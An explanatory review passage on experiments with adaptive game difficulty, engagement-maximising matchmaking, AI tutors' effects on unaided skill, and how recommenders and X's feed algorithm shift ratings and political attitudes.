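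Lomas and colleagues randomly assigned 10,478 sessions to versions of the game with targets of different widths. Players hit the narrowest targets 29 per cent of the time and the widest 63 per cent. With the widest targets they made 34 per cent more estimates and played 18 per cent longer, and engagement did not peak at moderate difficulty. Because players still missed the widest targets about a third of the time, even that version may have been too hard to bore them. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 69,642 sessions, targets covering up to 40 per cent of the line, and time limits of up to 30 seconds or more. Again, the easier the game, the longer people played. They concede that they had little data on success rates above 90 per cent, so engagement could still peak there.

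Stronger players played longer with a set of 45 different fractions than with a set of six, even though their success rates were about the same. Some of the boredom that designers blame on easy games may therefore come from repetition.

The experiments measured engagement as playing time, and most of the play took place during school hours. A child who kept playing a very easy version may have been enjoying it or putting off schoolwork. Lomas and colleagues describe a study by Abuhamdeh and Csikszentmihalyi that surveyed online chess players about their enjoyment after each game. Players enjoyed themselves most against opponents rated about 262 points above them, whom they would beat roughly one time in five. They also preferred close games, whoever won. But the chess players had chosen their opponents and could see their ratings, whereas the children were assigned a difficulty and had no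 way of knowing what it was.

Whether players choose their own difficulty seems to matter. *Is difficulty overrated?* reports an experiment with 10,472 sessions of an educational game, in which some players chose their difficulty and others were assigned it blindly. Moderately difficult levels were the most motivating for those who chose, and the easiest were the most motivating for those who didn't. Players who choose a medium level may already be more confident or more interested, so the result doesn't prove that choosing makes challenge enjoyable. But it does suggest that the chess and number-line results don't contradict each other.

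Most adaptive games set the difficulty without telling players, as Hamlet did, but Jenova Chen's flOw let players choose it. If people mainly seek challenge they have chosen, a silent system that developers score on playing time will tend to make the game easier.

### Maximising expected play

The games company Electronic Arts (EA) stopped targeting the flow channel. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017) object that earlier systems help a player out of immediate trouble without calculating how easy the game should be in the long run. Their system sets difficulty to maximise the number of rounds a person plays before quitting or finishing the game.

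The model covers games whose levels players must beat in order. Each point in it represents a level and an attempt at that level, such as the third attempt at level 40. From there a player can win and move to her first attempt at level 41, lose and move to her fourth attempt at level 40, or leave the game. The industry calls leaving "churn", and EA counts a player as churned after seven days without play.

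Let w be the chance of winning the round, and let a and b be the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss. The expected number of rounds from this point on is

R = 1 + w(1 − a)R₁ + (1 − w)(1 − b)R₂,

where R₁ is the expected number from the start of the next level and R₂ the expected number from the next attempt at this one. EA estimates a and b from the records of past players. The calculation starts at the end of the game, where no rounds remain, and works backwards, choosing at each point the win rate that makes R largest.

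Suppose a player quits after 2 per cent of her wins and 10 per cent of her losses, and the game never runs out of levels. At a win rate of 50 per cent, her chance of quitting in any round is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06, so she plays about 1/0.06, or 17, rounds on average. At a win rate of 80 per cent, the chance falls to 0.036 and she plays about 28 rounds. The calculation does not depend on whether she is getting better at the game.

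A limited supply of levels pulls the other way, because each win uses one up. With the same quitting rates, her expected number of rounds depends on how many levels remain:

| Levels left | 50% win rate | 80% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.7 | 27.8 |

The harder game produces more play when players are 15 or fewer levels from the end, and the easier game produces more when they are further away. On the last level R₁ is zero, so the system always chooses the hardest board it has. Xue and colleagues give this as a reason for counting rounds, since a system that counts them gains nothing by rushing players to the finish. EA's game had more than two hundred levels, so most players were a long way from the end.

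The formula assumes that the chance of quitting after a win doesn't depend on how easy the win was. R therefore changes in a straight line with w, so the best win rate is always the highest or lowest the game allows, unless every win rate gives the same R. In flow theory, however, players who win too easily get bored and become more likely to quit. If EA's players behaved that way, the model would make the game too easy for them.

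This deployed system has a long horizon, the condition under which Carroll and colleagues found that influencing people can improve a system's results. But its model doesn't include changes in players' tastes or skills. It holds one pair of quitting rates for each level and attempt, the same for every player, so the system can't plan to turn someone into a person who quits less. It could still change people without planning to, for example by getting them used to winning.

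### The test in a live game

EA tried the system in a mobile puzzle game in which players line up items of the same colour. Each board starts from one of 100 random arrangements, some much easier than others. On one level, players won 75 per cent of their attempts with the easiest arrangement and 15 per cent with the hardest. The system could set the difficulty by choosing the arrangement, and players had no way to notice. Xue and colleagues wanted a hidden control because players feel less pride in winning when they notice that the game has been made easier for them. Lomas and colleagues similarly predict that success motivates people more when they can credit it to their own competence.

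The game gave the control group arrangements at random, as it had always done. The treated group grew from 10 to 40 and then 70 per cent of players over about six months. Treated players played 4.4 to 7.9 per cent more rounds, depending on the phase and the type of phone, and spent 4.4 to 9.0 per cent more time in the game. Revenue didn't differ significantly. Xue and colleagues suggest that the system mostly kept people who were close to leaving, and that such people rarely spend money.

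The control group's boards did not adapt, so the trial measures the effect of the whole system. It can't separate the effect of adapting the difficulty from that of lowering it. That would take a third group whose boards were easier for everyone by the average reduction in the adaptive group. The gain is based on each group's total, scaled by its size, so it doesn't show how much came from people staying longer and how much from the same people playing more each day.

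### Matching players by their risk of leaving

In a game between two people, the opponent sets the difficulty. The usual practice is to pair players of similar skill. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, proposed pairing them to maximise engagement instead. (This is Zhengxing Chen, then an intern at EA, not the designer of flOw.)

The method has three parts. The first, a skill model, rates players from past results and uses two players' ratings to predict who will win. The second, a churn model, predicts whether a player will stop playing, given her recent record and the result of the coming match. In one of EA's games, about 2.7 per cent of players stopped for at least a week after two losses followed by a win, compared with 5.1 per cent after three losses, 3.7 per cent after three wins, and 4.9 per cent after two wins followed by a loss.

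The third part is a pairing algorithm. For every possible pair in the waiting pool, it adds the two players' risks of leaving, weighted by the chance of each match result. It then finds the set of pairs with the lowest total risk.

Suppose four people are waiting for a match. Ana and Ben are strong and have each just lost twice, while Cal and Dee are weak and have each just won twice. Strong players beat weak ones 90 per cent of the time, and there are no draws. The fair arrangement is Ana against Ben and Cal against Dee. One of the strong players wins and the other loses a third time, so their combined risk is 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8. The weak pair's combined risk is 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6, so the total for all four is 16.4.

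If Ana plays Cal and Ben plays Dee instead, the strong player in each match wins nine times in ten, ending both players' runs, and the two risks add up to 2.7 + 4.9 = 7.6. One time in ten the weak player wins, and they add up to 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8. The average is 7.72 per match, or about 15.4 for both, so the algorithm chooses the two mismatches. It chooses them because a win lowers the risk by 2.4 points for a player on a losing run but by only 1.2 for one on a winning run. If the strong players had been winning and the weak ones losing, the same calculation would have led to the fair pairing.

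Chen and colleagues also show when pairing equally skilled players is the best policy. If the chance of leaving depended only on the latest result, the best policy would depend on how players respond to draws, since pairing equals should produce the most of them. Pairing equals would be optimal if two players who drew were less likely to leave than a winner and a loser taken together, and the worst policy if they were more likely to leave.

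The published test was a simulation. Chen and colleagues fitted the models to 36.9 million matches by 1.68 million players, then simulated pools of 100 to 500 people and counted how many would play again within eight hours. Their method kept 0.7 per cent more players on average than pairing by skill in the four larger pools, but fewer in the smallest. They calculate that the advantage would grow to 15 per cent over 20 matches, but this assumes that the same gain recurs and compounds with every match.

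The simulation also used one churn model both to choose the pairs and to decide who left. It therefore shows that the algorithm can minimise predicted churn, but provides little evidence about whether real players would behave as the model predicts. Even under the model's assumptions, the best pairing in the largest pool kept 261 of 500 players, while the deliberately worst kept 258. The simulation also held every player's skill constant, so it can't show whether a run of mismatches teaches people less than a run of close games.

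### A trial with 330,000 players

*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence from a live game. It analyses an experiment that a mobile games company ran on another colour-matching puzzle, which people play for free and can pay to speed up. The experiment included about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in some week during the trial, which the company took as a sign that they might leave.

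The company randomly assigned 41.8 per cent of the players to easier boards. Every midnight for 50 days, its software counted the rounds each of these players had played over the previous week, making the next day's boards easier for those who had played less. For players just under the limit, the chance that pieces of the same colour would appear together was 20 per cent higher than in the normal game. For those who had played five rounds or fewer, it was twice as high. The control group played the normal game.

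This system adjusts difficulty based on how much people play, regardless of their ability. A weak player who struggles through 30 rounds a week gets no help, while an expert returning from a holiday gets an easier game.

On the first day, the easier boards raised the share of rounds won from 37 to 51 per cent. Treated players played 6.8 rounds instead of 5.6 and passed nearly twice as many new levels. More of them came back:

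| Played again within | Normal game | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| 7 days | 64.3% | 66.8% |
| 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Over 30 days, treated players played ten more rounds than the others, were active on about one more day, and reached an average level of 44 instead of 42. Ascarza and colleagues estimate that engagement rose by about 20 per cent overall. This is far more than the 9 per cent at EA, but EA's figure covers all the players in each group, while this one covers only people who had been playing little.

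### Why an easier game earned more

The company had expected easier boards to reduce its revenue. Players can buy "extras" to help them through a hard level, and the company's records showed more purchases per round on harder levels. But harder levels also lost more players, with a correlation of 0.88 between a level's difficulty and the share of players who reached it and then left the game.

In the trial, treated players' chance of using an extra in any given round fell from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent, while their chance of spending real money in a round stayed at about 0.13 per cent. But they played more rounds, so the number of rounds with a purchase rose by about a fifth on the first day, and total spending stayed higher over the month.

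Ascarza and colleagues estimate the added revenue at 7 or 8 cents a player over 30 days (they give both figures), using industry averages for advertising. Advertising accounts for 21 per cent of the added revenue and purchases for 79 per cent. A summary by Columbia Business School misreports these shares as a 21 per cent rise in advertising revenue and a rise of up to 79 per cent in purchases.

Purchases at the game's "gates" bear more directly on whether preferences changed. After level 40, and every 20 levels from there, a player must wait five days or pay about a dollar's worth of coins to continue. Both groups had the same options. Treated players spent real money in 0.124 per cent of the rounds they played while at a gate, compared with 0.105 per cent for the control group. Ascarza and colleagues attribute the difference to momentum, meaning that people who have just made progress want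 to make more.

A stronger wish to continue, shown in choices from the same menu, is consistent with the easier boards having changed players' preferences. But the easier boards also affected who reached a gate that day, so the players who faced the choice may have differed between the groups. The comparison also covers only the first day, when a good mood after an easy evening of play would have the same effect.

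### Taste and skill after the game

The two live trials pass the first of the four tests because players were assigned to versions at random. They do worse on the second. Treated players kept playing on different boards from everyone else, so they may have played longer because the boards were different, rather than because their preferences had changed.

Hidden adjustment also gives the groups different information about their own skill. A player who wins more often because the boards were secretly made easier will probably conclude that she is good at the game. If she then chooses a harder level, she may have come to prefer a challenge, or she may be overestimating her ability.

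Neither trial measured what players wanted once the adjustment had stopped. In the trial that Ascarza and colleagues describe, the effect on return visits was smaller at 14 days than at one day, and kept shrinking after that. They leave to later research how treated players would behave if the normal difficulty returned, and whether easier boards had hindered their skill. In the number-line game, players with the largest targets improved more slowly over their first 30 estimates, which gives some support to the concern about skill.

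Some people who play slot machines reach a trance-like state that gambling researchers call "dark flow". Csikszentmihalyi's tennis player stays in flow by getting better, but practice can't improve anyone's odds on a machine that pays out at random. Since people can be absorbed without any skill to build, absorption and long sessions are poor evidence that a game is developing its players' skills. An engagement score would not distinguish the two kinds of flow. Slot machines don't have to adapt to produce dark flow, so it is no evidence about the effect of adaptation.

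On the fourth test, neither company compared its system with one that pursued a different goal, such as increasing players' reported enjoyment or skill. Both trials compared an adaptive game with an ordinary one, so neither can separate the effect of adapting the difficulty from the effect of lowering it.

A company could fill much of this gap with the tools it already has. When a trial ends, it could give both groups the same boards for a week, tell them how hard each one is, and let them choose between an easy and a hard version. It could then measure skill by their win rates and preference for difficulty by their choices. The company would have to invite back everyone it had assigned to the trial, including those who had stopped playing, because easier boards keep some players who would otherwise have left. If those are the weaker players, the treated group would look less skilful at the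 end even if nobody had lost any skill.

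## Experiments on whether adaptive help builds or weakens skill

A game can keep people winning without improving their skill. This matters more in education and at work, because pupils eventually sit exams alone and programmers have to find the mistakes in code that an assistant wrote. Trials of adaptive teaching therefore often include a later test without the help, which the live game trials lacked.

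### Performance with help and skill without it

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does during practice, from learning, a lasting change in what they can do. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) measure learning by long-term retention or transfer to new problems, and warn that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning.

A chatbot makes performance an even less reliable measure of learning. A pupil who answers nine problems out of ten with its help may have understood the method or copied the answers, and her score is the same either way. Testing her without the chatbot separates what she knows from what it supplied. The test should come after a delay, because she can repeat steps a minute later that she will have forgotten by the next week. It should also use new problems, in case she remembers answers rather than methods.

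*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) defines K₀ and K₁ as a person's unaided ability before and after a period of use. A trial compares K₁ − K₀ between people who had the help and people who didn't.

### How a practice program sets difficulty

Math Garden is a website where children practise arithmetic through games that match problems to their ability. *Computer adaptive practice of Maths ability using a new item response model* (Klinkenberg et al., 2011) describes the site's method, which is based on the Elo system for rating chess players. Each answer counts as a match between the child and the problem, and changes both ratings.

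In a simplified version, a child with ability rating a has probability P = 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)) of solving a problem with difficulty rating d. After her answer, her rating becomes a + K(s − P), where s is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong, and K sets how far one answer can move a rating. The problem's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose her rating is 0.5, the problem's is −0.6 and K is 0.2. Her chance of success is 75 per cent. If she gets it right, her rating rises by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to 0.55, and the problem's falls to −0.65. If she gets it wrong, hers falls by 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 to 0.35, and the problem's rises to −0.45. A program set to a 75 per cent success rate then picks a problem rated about 1.1 below her new rating. At that success rate, three right answers cancel one wrong one, so her rating stays level unless she does better or worse than predicted.

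Math Garden's own formula also accounts for response time. Klinkenberg and colleagues tested the system with 3,648 children over ten months, and *CAT vs. FIT in undergraduate mathematics* describes the resulting measurements of ability as precise. But these measurements of performance inside the program don't show whether the children learned more than they would have from a fixed worksheet, or what success rate the program should aim for.

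### The 85 per cent rule

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, calculated the best success rate for a learner that sorts examples into two categories, such as dots drifting left and dots drifting right. The learner uses gradient descent, repeatedly making small adjustments to its internal settings to reduce its errors.

Let Δ be an example's distance from the boundary between the categories, so that a larger Δ is easier, and let β be the learner's precision, which grows with training. If the noise in its judgements follows a bell curve, its error rate is Φ(−βΔ), where Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. A small gain in precision reduces that error rate in proportion to

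Δ × φ(βΔ),

where φ is the height of the curve. With very hard examples Δ is close to zero, so extra precision barely helps. With very easy ones φ is close to zero, because the learner hardly ever makes a mistake. The product is largest when βΔ = 1, which gives an error rate of 15.87 per cent and a success rate of about 84, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85. As β grows, Δ has to shrink, so the examples must get harder as the learner improves.

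The peak is fairly broad. By the same formula, learning at a 75 per cent success rate is about 89 per cent as fast as at the peak, and at 95 per cent success it is 70 per cent as fast. It falls to a quarter of the peak speed only at 99 per cent success. The best error rate also depends on the noise, and rises to 25 per cent for noise with very heavy tails.

The rule was derived for a learner that never forgets, gets bored or gives up, and that can guess correctly half the time. Young (2022), a writer on study methods, nevertheless presented it as true of humans and machines alike. A child learning fractions does forget, and she could write down many more than two answers. Psyciencia reports that Wilson himself wouldn't tell students to aim for a B average, since the research covered only simple tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. The rule also maximises how quickly errors fall during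 training, which is a measure of performance.

### Difficulties that help

Some changes to how people practice reduce their performance at the time but improve retention later. Bjork and Bjork (2011) call these changes "desirable difficulties", which include spreading out study sessions, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice, and having people test themselves instead of rereading. *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) adds giving feedback only some of the time. Bjork and Bjork stress the word "desirable" because many difficulties are just obstacles, as when a pupil doesn't know the words in the question.

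A pupil with thirty problems on area, perimeter and volume might do all ten area problems first. She can use the same formula each time and may get nine right. If the program shuffles the thirty problems, she has to work out which formula applies each time and may get only six out of ten right. The shuffled order could still prepare her better for an exam, where nobody tells her which formula to use. But a program that chooses the order with the most correct answers during practice would group the problems by type.

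Asking the pupil which order she prefers may not help. Bjork and Yan (2016) explain that the feeling of ease is often as poor a guide to retention as current performance, so a system that tracks satisfaction may also choose worse practice. Even a rating system like Math Garden's could have the same problem. If a child gets a problem wrong after a week's break, a simple version lowers her rating and gives her easier problems, although the effort of remembering may have been what helped her learn.

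### An open chatbot and a guarded one

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot removes useful effort. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023.

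One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but used material from teachers and had instructions to give hints instead of answers. All three groups then took an exam without AI. Fan gives the results relative to the group without AI:

| | Practice with help | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
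| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable deficit |

Pupils who used either chatbot scored far higher in practice than pupils who used a textbook. On the exam, pupils who had used GPT Base scored lower than the textbook group, and there was no sign that the other chatbot did harm. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and so did worse on their own.

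Both versions ran on GPT-4, so using that model can't by itself explain the harm. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, its hints and its material from teachers, and the trial doesn't show which of them protected the pupils. The trial also had no group with a printed answer key. Pupils might have copied from a key just as readily, in which case the harm came from easy access to answers and not from a system that adapts to each message.

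### Two trials with adults in 2026

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. InfoQ (2026) describes the participants as mostly junior, though more than half reported at least seven years of coding.

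The average scores were 50 per cent with the assistant and 67 per cent without, according to InfoQ. The paper also gives the gap as 17 per cent, but the difference it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 per cent. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that allows comparison between different tests, where 0.1 SD is small. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The largest gap was on debugging questions, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

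Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
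| Asked questions at first, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked why the code works may already have been more curious programmers. The ratings also support Bjork and Yan's warning. Both groups reported high enjoyment, and those with the assistant found the task easier, so neither rating would have led a system that tracked it to give less help.

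*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of GPT-5 with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the solutions and would give one if they typed "answer?". Liu and colleagues then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, while the control group solved 74 per cent.

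That gap was probably inflated, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could solve three by using the assistant's answers. The second trial instead selected people by an unaided pretest, and the gap narrowed to 71 against 77 per cent, or 0.20 SD. In the third, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 against 89 per cent.

People could also skip a problem, with no penalty for a wrong answer and no effect on their pay. In the first trial, people who had lost the assistant skipped 20 per cent of the problems, compared with 11 per cent in the control group. In the reading trial the figures were 8 and 1 per cent. In the second trial they were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The choice between trying and skipping comes close to a preference, since both groups had the same problems and options.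 Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers made unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. But they tested people straight after taking the assistant away, so irritation at losing it could also have made people skip more.

In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent. This gap may partly reflect who chose each kind of help, so it doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers harmful. People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the control group, although both had practised without AI. The pretest hadn't detected a difference between these groups, so it probably missed some of what separates people who ask for answers from people who don't.

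### Trials in which help raised skill

Other trials found gains on unaided tests. Fan describes a 2026 experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, though they too had chosen how to use the assistant. By contrast, Barcaui (2025) gave students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT, and those who had used it freely scored 11 percentage points lower.

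A larger trial isolated the effect of adapting the order of practice problems to each student. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei in 2025. GPT-4o drafted the problems, and all students used the same chatbot, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. Half the students got the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the order for each student in the other half.

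Besides right and wrong answers, the program used a language model's estimates of how many serious attempts a student had made and how productive her conversations with the chatbot were. From this it estimated her starting level, her ceiling and her speed of learning. It simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the highest predicted performance, gave her the first problem in it, and repeated the calculation. Electronic Arts' puzzle game also planned ahead, but to maximise the number of rounds played.

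Among the 770 students analyzed, those who had the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without devices. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion is based on yearly progress in general skills and means little for a first programming course.

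Students with the adaptive order spent more time on the problems and made more attempts, but did not complete more of them. The extra time statistically accounts for nearly all of their learning gain, but the study did not assign time at random, so this does not show that the time caused the gain. Longer use went with more learning here, whereas players of an easier game may have played longer without learning more.

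The adaptive order also gave students harder problems on average, which might explain the gain by itself. Chung and colleagues reply that harder problems alone did not significantly raise scores in their pilot, but that analysis covered 28 students, too few to rule out this explanation.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi tested LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching, with 165 pupils in UK schools in May and June 2025. When pupils got a question wrong, they received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM. A person checked each of LearnLM's messages before they were sent.

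| After a mistake, pupils received | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| A prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| A human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, with a human checking | 93.0% | 66.2% |

LearnLM led the hints by nearly 28 points on the question the tutor had just discussed, but by 10 on the next topic. The companies emphasise its 5.5-point lead over human tutors, but the plausible range is −1.4 to +12.4, and they were evaluating their own product. The result also applies only to LearnLM supervised by expert tutors, who rewrote or edited about a quarter of its messages.

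Averages over many studies are also positive. Fan cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues that found a gain of about 0.7 SD in performance from using ChatGPT. A 2026 meta-analysis of mathematics teaching by Strohmaier and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.42 SD (range 0.13 to 0.72) and found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Neither average measures how much people could do later on their own. Researchers had measured no learner outcomes for some of the tutors listed in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026).

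### What separates the gains from the losses

Model version doesn't seem to explain why the findings differ. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in results between model versions, and people lost skill with both GPT-4 and GPT-5. A more likely explanation is how much work the system leaves to the learner. The chatbot in Taipei held back answers until students had tried, and LearnLM stepped in only after a mistake, whereas the assistants in the two trials with adults would give a full solution from the start. These trials also differed in subject, length and age group, so the comparison is only suggestive. The best randomised evidence on this point is still the gap between GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

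Leaving everything to the learner doesn't work either. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) with 329 students. Those who received only questions prompting them to reflect on their work revised it 12.1 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who also received direct advice. Revision rates don't measure skill, but a student who ignores a prompt is unlikely to learn much from it. In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), participants practised empathic conversation themselves while the AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by about 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

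The human tutors who checked LearnLM's messages had to judge how much effort a pupil would tolerate. Their most common reason for changing a message, in 44 per cent of cases, was to adjust the pace before the pupil became exasperated. One tutor recalled pupils who knew they had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking why. An AI tutor trained on pupils' ratings might learn to stop asking these pupils, but it might also learn to stop asking pupils who had only guessed.

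## Experiments with recommenders, in the laboratory and on live platforms

Changes in taste are harder to measure than changes in skill, because tastes have no right answers to test against. A recommender also changes what people see at the same time as it may be changing what they like, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In a laboratory, researchers can separate them by giving everyone the same songs or films and varying only the information that comes with them. They usually can't do this on a live platform, but they can follow people's normal watching, reading and listening there for weeks.

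### False predictions and people's own ratings

Some recommenders show a predicted rating with each item, such as 4.2 stars out of five, as an estimate of how much this user will like it. After watching or listening, the user gives her own rating, which the system uses to improve its predictions. The method assumes that her rating depends only on what she thought of the item.

In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review experiments that tested this assumption, most of them their own. The researchers raised or lowered a predicted rating and showed it to people before they watched or heard the item. Each extra star in the prediction raised people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on average, and lowering the prediction had the opposite effect. If the unaltered prediction for a comedy is 3 stars and viewers see 4.5 instead, their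 ratings rise by about half a star on average.

This happened with films, TV shows, songs and jokes, whether the researchers altered a real recommender's prediction or made one up. It also happened when people rated a programme they had just finished, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation.

People might have rated songs carelessly because no money was at stake. In later experiments, participants could buy songs at a price they named, from 0 to 99 cents. An extra star in the predicted rating they saw raised the price they were willing to pay by almost 20 per cent, even when they had to sample the song first. They can't simply have repeated the number they had seen, because the prediction was in stars and their answer was in cents.

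Adomavicius and colleagues call the effect "preference pollution", but it may not be a change in preference. A listener who trusts the recommender may take a high prediction as evidence that the song is better than it seemed on first hearing. The effect doesn't require personalisation, since the average rating from other users moved people's own ratings about as much as a personal prediction did. Showing both had no larger effect than showing one.

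Influencing people's own ratings seems to require a displayed rating. When people saw a list of their top recommendations without ratings, the list had no discernible effect on how they rated the items. A feed that ranks posts without showing a score may therefore not have this effect. When a rating was displayed, none of the seven tested designs removed its influence, although graphical displays weakened it. Few studies have looked at whether the influence lasts even a day.

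The distorted ratings also feed back into the recommender and make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a certain kind of film 3 stars without the system's influence, and the system predicts 4. She gives it about 3.35, so the system's error appears to be 0.65 of a star instead of 1. If the system then uses each rating as its prediction for the next such film, she gives the next two about 3.12 and 3.04. The error shrinks because each star of error in the prediction shifts her rating by less than a star. This bias by itself would therefore not drive ratings to an extreme, unlike the feedback loops in Jiang and colleagues' model, which can.

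### People who steer their recommender

Ratings and clicks can also mislead because users know that their behaviour affects what they will see next. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to measure how much people change their behaviour to get better recommendations later. They analysed data from 657 people, who each had two five-minute sessions with songs drawn at random from a bank of 196. The songs never depended on what people did, so any difference between the groups could come only from what the researchers had told them.

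Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the researchers wanted to know what people in general like. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.8 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.1 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the player more feedback.

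Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the player would rely more on likes and dislikes, and others that it would rely more on listening time. The first group gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, compared with 6.4 in the second. Strategy may not fully explain this difference. People who expected no recommendations had little to gain from adjusting their behaviour, yet the researchers found no significant evidence that they responded less to these instructions. Some of them may just have been trying to help.

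Afterwards, 60 per cent of those who expected recommendations said they had changed their behaviour between sessions. Since 41 per cent of the others said the same, the first figure probably overstates how many people were steering the player. When Cen and colleagues asked about the platforms people normally use, around 20 per cent clearly described trying to steer their recommendations. One participant hated a song by Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up in the hope of hearing similar bands. Others avoid liking a song they enjoy, in case the service recommends too many similar ones, or keep several accounts for different moods.

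A log of likes can therefore change when users' beliefs about the algorithm change, even if their tastes and the songs on offer stay the same. Random assignment doesn't solve this. If a company tests two recommenders and users believe that one of them tracks listening time, the two groups will give different numbers of likes for that reason alone. Surveys avoid part of the problem, because people's answers don't affect what they are recommended.

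### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used surveys to measure how a real feed affected political attitudes. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used an algorithm to reorder those posts, hide some of them and add posts from other accounts. Any user could switch between the tabs, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

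They recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who completed the final survey, 76 per cent had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, before the experiment, and 24 per cent the chronological one. Because feeds were assigned at random within each group, they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the other 3,759.

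| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Found investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on shifted an index of all the policy and current-news questions by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (plausible range 0.04 to 0.21). This is a small effect, enough to take a person from the middle of the group that kept the chronological feed to about the 55th percentile. The separate measures shifted by similar amounts: 0.11 SD for policy priorities, 0.08 for views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and 0.12 for pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine. The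 algorithm did not change a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

Among people who left the algorithmic feed, the index rose by 0.02 SD, with a plausible range of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 inferred from the reported p-value. If switching the algorithm off had simply reversed the effect, the index would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a reversal, especially as this group was three times as large as the other.

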